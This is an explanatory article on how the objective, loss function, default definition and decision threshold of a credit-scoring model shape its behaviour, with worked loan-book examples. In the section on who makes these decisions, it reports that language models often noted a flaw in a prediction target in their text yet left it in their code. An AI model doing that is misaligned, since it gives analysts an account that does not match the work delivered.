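# Choosing the objective of a machine-learning system: what a loan-approval model should be trained to do

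## What is an objective function, and what does its designer decide?

An objective function is a rule that gives each candidate solution a single number, which a training or selection procedure then makes as large or as small as it can. In machine learning, the candidates are different versions of a program that predicts or decides, and the procedure keeps the version with the best number. People choose the rule, and anything they leave out of it affects the result only by accident. Two teams with the same data and software can therefore end up with systems that behave quite differently if they choose different rules.

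Lending shows this clearly because its outcomes are measured in dollars. Suppose a lender can afford only one of three books, or sets of loans held by one lender. Each book contains 100 one-year loans of $10,000, and each default (a borrower's failure to repay as agreed) costs the lender $6,000. Book A's borrowers are very safe and pay low interest. Book B's borrowers are riskier and pay more. In both books, borrowers default independently of one another. Book C's borrowers look safer than Book B's and pay the same interest, but they all depend on one employer. In 5% of years, that employer fails and all 100 borrowers default. In other years, none do.

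| Book | Chance of default | Gain per repaid loan | Pattern of defaults | Mean yearly profit | Average profit in the worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $200 | independent | $7,600 | about −$13,600 |
| B | 8% | $1,200 | independent | $62,400 | about +$19,000 |
| C | 5% | $1,200 | all or none | $84,000 | −$600,000 |

The mean profit for Book B, for example, is 92 × $1,200 − 8 × $6,000 = $62,400. The last column shows the average profit over the worst 5% of years, which for Book C are the years when the employer fails.

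A lender who wants the borrowers most likely to repay picks book A, one who wants to limit the damage of a bad year picks B, and one who wants the highest expected profit picks C. All three lenders know the same probabilities, and none has made a mistake. Lending to safe borrowers does not necessarily make a loan book safe. Book A earns so little on each repaid loan that a fourth default puts the year into loss, which happens about one year in seven, while book B stays in profit until the seventeenth default.

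### How training uses the number

A model is a formula that turns a description of a case into an output. A loan model might take an applicant's income, debts and history of late payments and return a probability of default. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, such as the weight it gives to each past late payment. Training is the search for good parameter values. *Learning by Design* (Enni and Assent, 2021) separates the model from the "learner", the program that people write to carry out this search. The model's behaviour follows from how developers design the learner, and they rarely set that behaviour directly.

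The search needs past cases with known outcomes. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) uses a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, with ten facts about each and a record of whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The usual search procedure is gradient descent, which starts with arbitrary parameter values and uses them to make predictions for past borrowers. It computes a loss for each prediction based on how far it is from the actual outcome, averages the losses, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats.

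Suppose that only the last of four past borrowers defaulted, and that the penalty for each prediction is the squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (0 for repayment, 1 for default). Parameters that give everyone a 10% chance of default incur penalties of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.21. Parameters that give the first three borrowers 15% and the last one 40% average about 0.11. Training to minimize the average penalty would select the second set over the first, even though it does slightly worse on every borrower who repaid.

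In symbols, for past cases z₁ to zₙ, training looks for the model h that minimises

(1/n) × [ℓ(h; z₁) + ℓ(h; z₂) + … + ℓ(h; zₙ)]

where ℓ is the charge for one case. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, "risk" being their traditional word for average loss. As Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, explain, the real aim is a low average on future cases. The past average is a usable substitute when past and future cases come independently from the same source. A lender that trains on boom years and lends into a recession has lost that assurance.

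The loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction lies from what happened, and training minimises it. A reward function scores the actions or outputs of a system that learns by trial and error, and training maximises it. A program that approved or refused applicants itself and was scored on the profit from each loan would be learning from a reward, though it would get no repayment record for the applicants it refused. An evaluation metric is a number people compute to judge a finished model or compare it with other models, normally on cases kept out of training.

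The metric can be the same function as the loss. *Metrics and scoring*, part of the manual for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, recommends this once the designer has found a function suited to the quantity to be predicted. One technical reason for the two to differ is that gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly as the parameters change, while a count of wrong decisions changes in jumps. Enni and Assent point out that developers sometimes accept an objective that represents their task less accurately because a powerful search method can optimize it.

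### The decisions inside "the objective"

"Train it to predict default" sounds like a complete instruction, but it leaves at least six matters open.

One is the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* defines the target for scores built on credit-bureau records as going 90 or more days past due on any obligation in the 24 months after scoring. For the lender with the three books, this definition would count a borrower who repays its loan in full but falls 90 days behind on a credit card as a failure. It would also count a borrower who pays 80 days late as a success, however much the lender spent chasing the money. The 24-month window is also twice the life of the loan. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes credit scoring as starting with the choice of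 target and time windows, before anyone cleans the data or selects variables.

The designer chooses the loss per case separately. If a lender wants to forecast the dollars lost on each loan, the choice can change the forecast substantially. A loan in Book B loses nothing with probability 92% and $6,000 with probability 8%. The best forecast is the mean, $480, under squared error, but the median, $0, under absolute error. A model trained on absolute error would therefore forecast no loss on any loan in the book. Either choice would look reasonable in code. For a yes-or-no target such as default, designers commonly use log loss, which favours accurate probabilities.

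The designer must then decide how to combine the cases. Averaging is so common that many designers never notice they have chosen it. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) contrasts the many losses in use with the "single de facto standard" of taking their expected value. Holland and Tanabe list situations in which a model with the best average can still produce very poor results, such as when the data contain small groups or when catastrophes are rare. One alternative is conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen percentage of the worst cases, which the last column of the table applies to yearly profit. Book C's average profit is $21,600 a year higher than Book B's, but its average in the worst 5% of years is about $619,000 lower.

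The definition of a "case" matters here as much as the formula. In both Book B and Book C, the worst 5% of individual loans are defaults costing $6,000 each, so a tail measure applied to individual loans gives the two books the same result. To distinguish them, the lender has to apply the measure to whole years. Changing how losses are combined can also have no effect. *Criterion Collapse* shows that when the loss records only whether a prediction was right or wrong, a wide range of criteria lead to the same model, the one with the fewest errors.

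Constraints are limits that a solution must respect, however well it scores on the objective. The lender could allow at most ten borrowers per employer, which rules out Book C without changing the profit objective. Chi and Birbil restrict their credit model to whole-number weights, for instance from −5 to 5, so that people can read and use it easily. They also let designers fix the direction of an effect, so that a missed payment, for example, can never improve an applicant's score. They express their preference for few variables as a penalty in the objective on each variable used. Unlike a constraint, this penalty can be outweighed by a large enough gain elsewhere.

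Someone must also choose the rule that turns a probability of default into a lending decision. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* likens the probability to a forecast of rain and the decision to choosing whether to take an umbrella. Unless the user changes the setting, the library's yes-or-no classifiers predict an event when its probability exceeds 0.5. No loan in the three books has a default chance above 8%, so a lender who kept that cut-off would approve them all. The developers warn that 0.5 suits few real uses, and they give an insurance example in which a business measure lowers the cut-off to about 0.02. But a cut-off misses risks that don't show up in each borrower's own probability. At 6%, the lender would refuse Book B and accept Book C, where the danger is that borrowers default together.

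The cut-off also affects what an audit finds. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that the cut-off may reflect a lender's appetite for risk or a supervisor's requirements, and that many fairness measures are based only on the resulting approvals and refusals. A lender can therefore make a model look more or less fair by moving the cut-off, without changing any applicant's score.

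The designer's last decision is which metric to use for choosing between finished models. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide when defaults are rare. A model that predicted repayment for everyone would be right about 98% of Book A. Lenders often use the AUROC instead, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* cautions that the AUROC can be high even when a model does badly on the rare class, and describes average precision, which focuses on how well the model finds defaulters, as more robust. Chi and Birbil object that the AUROC covers the whole ranking and does not depend on the cut-off in use, so a model can have the highest AUROC and still be imprecise about borderline applicants.

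Chi and Birbil's comparison of three scoring systems shows how much these choices can differ between models that look alike. All three systems add up small whole-number points, so a lender could describe any of them as "a points-based credit score". SLIM minimises the number of misclassified cases and returns only a yes or no. RISKSLIM minimises log loss and returns probabilities. Their own system maximises "net benefit", which in lending would rise with every defaulter the model flags and fall, by an amount that depends on the cut-off, with every good borrower it flags by mistake.

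### Who makes these decisions

Designers leave some of these choices to software defaults, and now leave others to AI assistants, which analysts increasingly ask to write the modelling code. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested how well 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic handle the choice of target. One task concerned a child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide which reports to investigate and need to know how likely a child is to be referred again if they do *not* investigate. The records, however, mix children who received an investigation and services with children who did not. A model that learns from all of them can rate a child as low-risk because help worked for similar children in the past. The same problem can arise in lending. If staff used to telephone shaky borrowers every month and the calls prevented some defaults, the recorded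 defaults understate the risk of lending without the calls.

Zhang and Coston looked for a simple remedy, which is to train only on the cases without intervention. This works if the recorded facts account for who received an intervention and if similar people went without one. Given just a task description and the data, the six older models never produced suitable code for the child-welfare task or a similar healthcare task. The five newer models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. They did so in 78% of responses on a job-training task, and the researchers suspect this is because that dataset is famous in the literature on this problem. When also given a few plain sentences about how the intervention affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, the newer models produced 448 suitable responses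 out of 450, so they were able to do the task once they were told what the prediction was for.

In 57% of their child-welfare responses without that guidance, the newer models acknowledged the problem in the accompanying text but left it in the code. An attentive analyst could catch this, but there is reason to doubt that analysts often challenge a model's choices. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners evaluate a programme with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. One decision was the outcome measure, which Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment* as a choice between crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost. The practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four decisions, compared with the 50%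 expected by chance, and Zhang and Coston put the figure for the outcome measure at 92%. Because both options were defensible, these figures do not show experts accepting mistakes, but they do show that a coin flip determined what most of the experts measured. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the practitioners to justify their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent.

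## What does a model learn when it is trained to predict repayment?

With a suitable loss function, a model trained to predict repayment learns a default rate for each kind of applicant, meaning the share of similar past borrowers whom the lender recorded as defaulting. Whether that share is the number the lender needs depends on how the lender defined default and who received loans.

### Why log loss leads to true probabilities

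Let q be the model's predicted probability of default. Log loss charges −ln(q) if the borrower defaults and −ln(1 − q) if the borrower repays, where ln is the natural logarithm. A confident prediction costs almost nothing when it is right and a great deal when it is wrong. If the true probability of default is p, the expected charge is

L(q) = −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope, as q changes, is

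(q − p) / [q(1 − q)]

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected charge therefore falls until q reaches p and then rises. For a borrower from Book B, whose true chance of default is 8%, the expected charge is 0.279 at a prediction of 8%, 0.332 at 2% and 0.334 at 20%.

Expected squared error is also lowest only when q equals p. It is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when q equals p. The second comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and no prediction can reduce it.

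Training a model to minimise absolute error does not give accurate probabilities. The expected error is p + (1 − 2p)q, or 0.08 + 0.84q for the Book B borrower, which is lowest at q = 0. The model would predict no chance of default for anyone whose true chance was below 50%.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Log loss and squared error are both strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed proper scoring rules in the 1970s to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

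Two strictly proper rules can still produce different models, because a formula with few parameters cannot match every borrower's probability, and the rules weight its errors differently. Squared error penalises predicting 0.1% when the true probability is 2.1% as much as predicting 48% when it is 50%. Log loss penalises the first error about 55 times as much as the second, so training on it favours accuracy about the safest and riskiest borrowers.

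A lender can't observe p for a single borrower, so it has to check predictions in groups. Predicted probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes a simple check. If a model predicts a 5% chance of default for each of 100 customers, about five should have defaulted after 12 months. If defaults are independent, anything from one to nine would be unsurprising. In Book C, borrowers default all together or not at all, so a correct 5% forecast would fail this check every year.

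### Forecasting an amount

A lender may also need to forecast dollar amounts, such as the loss on each loan that defaults. Suppose the lender loses $1,000 on 60% of defaulted $10,000 loans, $4,000 on 25% and the full $10,000 on 15%.

As with the Book B loans in the previous section, minimizing squared error gives the mean, here $3,100, and minimizing absolute error gives the median, here $1,000. Raising the forecast by a dollar from the median increases the absolute error by a dollar in 60% of cases and reduces it by a dollar in only 40%. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, gives different weights to underestimates and overestimates. With a weight of 0.9 on underestimates and 0.1 on overestimates, minimizing it gives the 90% quantile, the smallest amount that covers the loss in at least 90% of cases, here $10,000.

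| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average quantile loss (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 14.4 million | **$2,100** | $1,890 |
| $3,100 | **10.0 million** | $2,520 | $1,260 |
| $10,000 | 57.6 million | $6,900 | **$690** |

A lender that used the median forecast to budget for 100 defaults would set aside $100,000 against expected losses of $310,000, even though the forecast would be correct by the standard used to train the model.

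If default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, the mean outcome is the probability of default, so a model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict that probability. When default is less likely than repayment, the median outcome is 0, so a model trained to minimize absolute error learns to predict 0.

An expert can score worse than someone with no information if the loss function doesn't match the type of forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset and three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process behind the prices and forecast the true mean each day, the "optimist" always forecast 5 and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61, but the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The statistician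 had forecast means, whereas medians minimise expected absolute error. A forecaster with the same knowledge who forecast medians scored 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever commissions a forecast should either disclose the loss function in advance or name the summary they want, such as the mean or the median.

Some summaries of a distribution are not the best prediction under any loss function. Gneiting shows that this is true of conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst cases, so a lender cannot compare forecasts of that figure alone by averaging an error over past cases.

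Matching the loss to the desired summary determines what the best possible model would report, but it does not guarantee the best results from limited data. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) trained models to predict how large another model's errors would be on twenty regression and classification problems. They sometimes predicted one error measure better by training on a different one and converting the results. Training on a logistic measure, which gives extreme errors less weight, often worked better than training directly on squared or absolute error.

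### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Suppose a lender pools equal numbers of borrowers from two loan books. Each borrower in Book A has a 2% chance of default and each borrower in Book B has an 8% chance, so the overall default rate is 5%. The table compares the expected results of four models. A predicted chance of default above 50% counts as a prediction of default.

| Predictions for the two groups | Accuracy | AUC | Squared error | Log loss |
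|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 8% (the truth) | 95% | 0.66 | 0.047 | 0.188 |
| 5% for everyone | 95% | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.199 |
| 20% and 40% | 95% | 0.66 | 0.114 | 0.397 |
| 0% for everyone | 95% | 0.50 | 0.050 | infinite |

All four are 95% accurate because each in effect predicts that everyone repays. Accuracy is a proper scoring rule, as Gneiting and Raftery note, but not a strictly proper one. The true probabilities get the best available score, but so does any other set of predictions in which each is on the same side of 50% as the true probability.

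AUC, also called AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, with ties counted as half. A model that can't tell borrowers apart scores 0.50. In the pooled book, 80% of defaulters and 48% of borrowers who repaid come from the riskier group, so the true probabilities have an AUC of 0.66.

Since AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, the third model ties with the first even though its probabilities are five to ten times too high. A lender could rely on the third model to pick the safest half of its applicants, but interest rates or reserves based on its probabilities would be badly wrong. Credit scores also give only an order. *Credit Scores* (2024) describes them as ranking consumers by their chance of default, so a lender that wants a probability has to estimate separately the one that corresponds to each score.

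The second model is calibrated, since 5% of the borrowers do default, but it gives the lender no way to choose between them. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as making predictions as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated. Log loss and squared error reflect both qualities, but the first two models differ little on either measure because most of the penalty comes from uncertainty that neither model can remove.

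### What counts as default

The public dataset of 150,000 borrowers in the previous section is called "Give Me Some Credit". It comes from a competition to predict financial distress within two years, according to the dataset repository OpenML (2023). Its label, 90 days overdue or worse, does not record how much a lender lost or whether the borrower paid in full on day 91. Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* that the dataset describes people who already had credit. A lender that used it to judge new applicants would be assuming the same patterns hold for them.

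Other lenders and researchers use different cutoffs. According to *A Markov Chain approach to determine the optimal performance period* (2011), the earliest scorecards had targets as simple as whether a customer would fall 30 days behind in the next six months. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) uses 60 or more days behind within 18 months of the start of the loan. *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026) counts Canadian credit-card customers as bad if they fall 90 days behind within 18 months or if the lender writes off the debt. Lenders can write off a debt because the customer has died, so a model trained on this label learns partly to predict death. Customers with too little data receive no label.

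These differences can change which of two borrowers is labeled bad. Suppose one often pays 40 days late but always pays, and the other pays on time for 20 months and then stops for good. A label of 30 days late within six months marks the first as bad and the second as good, while a label of 90 days late within two years does the reverse.

Training data for a repayment model needs a rule for labelling restructured loans. Brunholm and colleagues use data from the Danish lender Nykredit and follow European Banking Authority guidelines, under which any of seven events within 12 months counts as default. One is restructuring a distressed borrower's loan in a way that lowers its net present value (what the remaining payments are worth today) by at least 1%. On a loan worth $10,000, new terms that cost the lender $100 or more would count as a default under this rule. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA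 publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026) reports that the authority reviewed the 1% threshold and kept it. If a lender instead counted every rescued borrower who kept to the new terms as a success, its model would learn to treat people who needed rescuing as good risks.

Early repayment usually counts as a success, since the borrower never falls behind. But if the $1,200 gain on a Book B loan builds up evenly over the year, a borrower who repays after three months brings in only about $300. This borrower gets the same default label as one who stays the full year, which is one reason a lender might make profit the target instead.

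The 90-day convention is based more on history than on evidence. *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019) notes that banks commonly used three missed payments long before international banking rules standardised the definition, and that the financial consequences of a given cut-off are not readily known. It proposes simulating loan books and picking the cut-off that minimises the lender's losses, but this procedure proved workable for only some kinds of risk. *Simulation-based optimisation of the timing of loan recovery across different portfolios* (2020) gives the usual range as 30 to 180 days and notes that managers use considerable discretion. It repeats the statistician David Hand's 2001 argument that there is little point in perfecting a model whose outcome variable is arbitrary.

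Botha, Oberholzer and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and comparing SICR-events for classifying impaired loans under IFRS 9*, measured how much the definition of the target can change a model. Their models used South African mortgage data to predict whether a borrower would be at least one payment behind a given number of months later, which is an early warning of default rather than default itself. They changed only the number of months and kept the input variables and the type of model the same.

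| Months ahead | AUC |
|---|---|
| 3 | 91.3% |
| 6 | 88.5% |
| 12 | 84.8% |
| 24 | 80.6% |
| 36 | 79.0% |

A lender choosing a definition by AUC would pick three months, because that outcome is the easiest to predict. Botha and colleagues rule that window out because the share of loans that met the three-month definition did not track the rise in defaults during the 2008 financial crisis. With windows of six to twelve months, the share rose by two to three percentage points going into the crisis.

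The same caution applies to studies of default itself. Harris (2013), in *Quantitative credit risk assessment using support vector machines*, found that models built on a broad definition of default (under 90 days overdue) can outperform models built on a narrow one (over 90 days). But a broad definition also gives the model more examples of default to learn from, and predicting mild lateness better may not help a lender much if it loses money only on severe cases. Kennedy, Mac Namee and colleagues (2013), in *A window of opportunity*, report that lenders often choose the time window arbitrarily, which makes predictions unstable. According to Botha and colleagues' summary of that work, short windows gave volatile results and long ones gave inaccurate models.

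### The applicants who never got a loan

However a lender defines default, it can observe repayment only among people who borrowed, so it doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This problem, called selective labels, can make a model badly wrong about new applicants even when it is perfectly calibrated on past loans.

Suppose 1,000 applicants submit identical applications. In interviews, a loan officer learns that 500 of them have relatives who would help with payments, but doesn't record this. Those 500 would default 5% of the time, and the other 500 would default 25% of the time. The officer lends only to the first group, so the records show 500 loans and 25 defaults. A model trained on these records with log loss correctly learns that borrowers with such applications default 5% of the time. If the lender then replaces the officer with the model and approves all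 1,000 applicants, it should expect 150 defaults, but the model predicts 50.

The problem is milder if the officer used only facts that the lender recorded. Approved and refused applicants with the same recorded facts would then default at the same rate. The model's predictions would be wrong only for types of applicant whom the officer always refused, because it would have to extrapolate to them.

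Selective labels also distort tests of a model. If the lender with the pooled book uses the true probabilities to approve only the 2% group, every approved borrower has the same prediction. The model's AUC on approved loans is then 0.50, the same as random ranking, even though the model correctly identified the safer half of the applicants.

Lenders have two main remedies. One is reject inference, a family of methods that estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid and add the estimates to the training data. The other is to approve a random sample of the applicants they would otherwise refuse and record whether they repay.

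The simplest kind of reject inference assumes that refused applicants behave like approved ones with the same recorded facts. For the 1,000 applicants above, it would estimate a 5% default rate for the refused group, whose true rate is 25%. A lender could instead assume that refused applicants default at twice the rate of approved ones, which would give 10%, but it could not learn from its records that the right multiple was five.

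Letting the model label the refused applicants doesn't help. Suppose the lender adds each one to the data with the model's own prediction as the label, so that someone with a predicted default risk of 5% counts as 5% of a default and 95% of a repayment. By the derivation at the start of this section, log loss on that case is lowest at a prediction of 5%, so retraining would not change a model that already minimised log loss.

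*RMT-Net* (2022) trains one model to predict refusal and default together, arguing that the two are related. Its evidence comes from Lending Club, an online lender whose public data include the characteristics of refused applicants. Refused applicants differ from approved ones in credit score, debt relative to income, loan amount and length of employment, and the paper concludes that they are more likely to default. That is plausible, but the data contain no repayment outcomes for them. The approach also relies on past refusals having reflected risk. If officers refused some applicants out of prejudice, the model could learn to treat those applicants' traits as signs of default.

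A model's agreement with past refusals is weak evidence that either is right. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a model built on approved applicants to 264 refused ones. The model rated none of them low-risk, which the paper takes as a sign that the refusals were sound and that the model works for refused applicants too. But no one knows whether those businesses would have repaid, and a model trained on loans the underwriters chose could share the underwriters' mistakes.

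The evidence on reject inference is hard to improve for the same reason. Checking an estimate requires the real outcome, which exists only if someone made the loan. Researchers can hide the outcomes of some approved loans and test whether a method recovers them, but they have to decide how the hidden loans differ from the rest without knowing how refused applicants differ from approved ones. Lenders can also look up whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but this leaves out anyone whom every lender refused, and the other loans may have been smaller or cheaper.

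Random approval needs no assumption about why the officer refused people. If the lender approves 100 of the 500 refused applicants at random, about 25 will default. Each of the 100 stands for five refused applicants, so the lender gives each one five times the normal weight in training. With 25 defaults among the applicants the officer approved and 5 × 25 = 125 from the random approvals, the weighted data contain 150 defaults among 1,000 applicants, which is the correct 15%.

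Making those 100 loans to get this information would lose the lender about $60,000, using Book B's figures of $1,200 gained on each repaid loan and $6,000 lost on each default. The estimate would still be imprecise, since a sample of that size would typically put the refused group's default rate somewhere between 17% and 33%. Halving the uncertainty would take 400 loans and lose about $240,000. If default is defined over two years, the lender also has to wait two years for the answer and assume that the economy has not changed much in the meantime. The 25 borrowers who default would be left with damaged credit records and debts they could not afford.

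## When does the best predictor fail to earn the most?

Real models are only roughly right, and the one with the best prediction score can earn less than a rival if its errors fall near the lender's cut-off, or if loans with the same chance of default pay different amounts. If a model gave the lender each applicant's true probability of default, and the lender knew what each loan would gain or lose, no other model could earn it a higher average profit. Pricing complicates this, because the interest rate affects who applies and who repays.

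### The break-even threshold

Let g be the lender's gain if a borrower repays, l the loss if the borrower defaults, and p the probability of default. The expected profit on the loan is (1 − p)g − pl. Refusing the applicant earns nothing, so the lender should approve whenever this figure is above zero, which means whenever

p < g / (g + l)

The right-hand side is the break-even threshold. It is 16.7% for Book B, where the gain is $1,200 and the loss is $6,000. For Book A, where the gain is $200 and the loss is the same, it is 3.2%. An applicant with a 10% chance of default is therefore worth lending to on Book B's terms but not on Book A's.

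In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general rule for any two-way decision whose errors have different costs. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the gain to the loss, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Under this rule, a lender should sometimes act against the likelier outcome. At Book B's prices, it should refuse an applicant with a 20% chance of default, even though four in five such applicants would repay.

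The threshold depends heavily on how much the lender recovers after a default. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a simple case in which the lender earns the interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole principal on a defaulted one. The threshold then doesn't depend on the size of the loan, and at 12% interest it is 10.7%. Book B's borrowers also pay 12%, and its threshold is six points higher only because the lender recovers $4,000 of every $10,000 in default.

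It is easy to make mistakes when writing down the gains and losses. The German credit dataset, which scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses as its example, comes with a cost of 5 for lending to a bad customer, 1 for refusing a good one and 0 for a correct decision. Elkan calls this table incoherent, because refusing an applicant leaves the lender with the same cash whether or not that person would have repaid. The mistake does not change the cut-off, which is a one-in-six chance of default either way, but it does distort totals. If a good loan earns 1 unit, a bad loan loses 5 and a refusal earns nothing, then lending to four good customers earns 4 units. A group with one customer of each type (good and bad, approved and refused) loses the lender 4. The difference between the two groups is 8 units, but it comes out as 6 when calculated from the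 cost table.

Counting the gain twice does more damage. If a designer records a $1,200 loss for refusing a good borrower and also a $1,200 gain for approving one, the threshold rises to 2,400 / 8,400, or 28.6%, and the lender starts making loans that lose money on average. Elkan advises recording every outcome as a benefit, positive or negative, measured from the lender's position before the decision.

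### Two calibrated models

Suppose a lender with Book B's prices has four equally large groups of applicants and a choice of two models.

| True default rate | Expected profit per loan | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,128 | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | $840 | 5% | 3% |
| 14% | $192 | 17% | 14% |
| 20% | −$240 | 17% | 20% |

Both models are calibrated, since the average default rate among groups with the same prediction equals that prediction. Model 1 has the lower log loss, which exceeds that of the true probabilities by about 0.0016 on average, compared with 0.0037 for Model 2.

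The lender nevertheless earns less with Model 1. The model estimates the 14% group's risk at just above the 16.7% threshold, so the lender refuses a profitable group and earns an average of $492 per applicant. With Model 2, the lender refuses only the 20% group and earns an average of $540. Log loss penalises Model 2 heavily for failing to separate the 1% group from the 5% group, but this lender loses no money from that failure because it would approve both groups anyway.

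Switching to another general-purpose score does not solve the problem. Squared error happens to favour Model 2, which is the right choice here. But if the lender charged Book A's prices, with a threshold of 3.2%, it would approve the unprofitable 5% group using Model 2 and earn $7 per applicant, compared with $34.50 using Model 1. The better model depends on the threshold, which neither log loss nor squared error takes into account.

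A lender using the true probabilities would earn $540 at the first set of prices and $34.50 at the second, as much as with the better model each time. Better prediction is therefore still worth having, and in practice it often raises profit. *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) estimates that raising a model's Gini statistic (a rescaled version of AUC) by 5% would add about $500,000 a month to the profit of the lending process it examines and let the lender accept 3.5% more applicants.

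### Judging a model by money

Net benefit, the measure that Chi and Birbil maximise, builds the threshold into the score. If t is the cut-off, it equals

(share of applicants who are defaulters and refused) − (share who are good borrowers and refused) × t / (1 − t)

At a cut-off of 16.7% the multiplier is 0.2, or $1,200 divided by $6,000. Model 1 refuses defaulters making up 8.5% of all applicants and good borrowers making up 41.5%, so its net benefit is 0.085 − (0.2 × 0.415) = 0.002. Model 2's net benefit is 0.05 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.01. Multiplying these by the $6,000 loss gives $12 and $60 per applicant, which is what each model adds to the $480 per applicant the lender would earn by approving everyone.

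Chi and Birbil's scorecard for the Give Me Some Credit data shows how one model can serve lenders with different thresholds. It assigns points based on five facts about a borrower. For instance, a past late payment adds 9 points, and using all of one's credit limit adds 10. The risk of serious delinquency is 2.8% for borrowers with up to 9 points, 14.0% for those with 10 to 14, and 26.8% for those with 15 to 17. If delinquency cost the same as default does in the running example, a lender with Book A's prices would lend to borrowers with up to 9 points, and one with Book B's would lend to those with up to 14. Chi and Birbil also prove that a high net benefit across a set of thresholds guarantees a minimum quality of ranking, but a good ranking does not guarantee a high net benefit.

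Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, adapt accuracy by weighting each kind of case by the cost of misclassifying it. In their example, 20 of 100 cases are positive, and missing one costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A classifier that never raises an alarm is 80% accurate and costs 180 units. Another catches 15 of the 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms, so it is only 65% accurate but costs 75 units. Weighted accuracy correctly ranks the second classifier higher, at about 71% compared with 30%. When every error of a given kind costs the same, maximising weighted accuracy is equivalent to minimising total cost. When costs vary from case to case, the two tend to agree but are not equivalent.

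Real loan data show how much the cut-off alone can matter. Gramespacher and Posth (2021), in *Employing Explainable AI to Optimize the Return Target Function*, fitted one model to 70% of 4,514 loans and tested two cut-offs on the rest. They treated every loan as $1 that earned about $0.15 if repaid and lost $0.80 if the borrower defaulted.

| Cut-off | Defaulters refused | Good borrowers refused | Accuracy | Profit on 1,355 test loans |
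|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (approve everyone) | 0 | 0 | 89.0% | $60.74 |
| 40% (best accuracy in training) | 52 | 25 | 91.0% | $98.61 |
| 17% (best profit in training) | 84 | 118 | 86.5% | $110.33 |

The cut-off that maximised profit earned 12% more than the one that maximised accuracy, although approving everyone would have been more accurate. The break-even formula gives a cut-off of 15.7% for these prices, close to the 17% that Gramespacher and Posth found by search, so a lender with calibrated probabilities could have calculated nearly the same cut-off without searching. The dollar figures depend on assumed prices and recoveries because the dataset did not record the size of each loan.

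### Expected maximum profit

A lender rarely knows in advance how much it will lose on a default. Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues (2014), in *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures*, deal with this by averaging over the possible losses. Let λ be the share of a loan that the lender loses if the borrower defaults, and r the return on a repaid loan. Compared with lending to everyone, a cut-off t adds a profit per dollar requested of

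λ × D(t) − r × G(t)

where D(t) is the share of applicants who are defaulters and refused, and G(t) the share who are good borrowers and refused. The expected maximum profit is the result of finding the best cut-off for each value of λ, taking the profit at that cut-off, and averaging these profits according to how likely each λ is.

Suppose the loss on a Book B default is equally likely to be $2,000 or $10,000, which still averages $6,000. If the lender using Model 2 knew the loss would be $2,000, its cut-off would be 37.5%, and it would approve all four groups and earn $880 per applicant. If it knew the loss would be $10,000, it would approve only the two safest groups and earn $432. The average is $656, which is $176 more than lending to everyone. But a lender that has to set its cut-off before learning the loss does best by using the average loss, and it earns $540. So Verbraken and colleagues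 describe their measure as an upper bound on the profit a lender can achieve.

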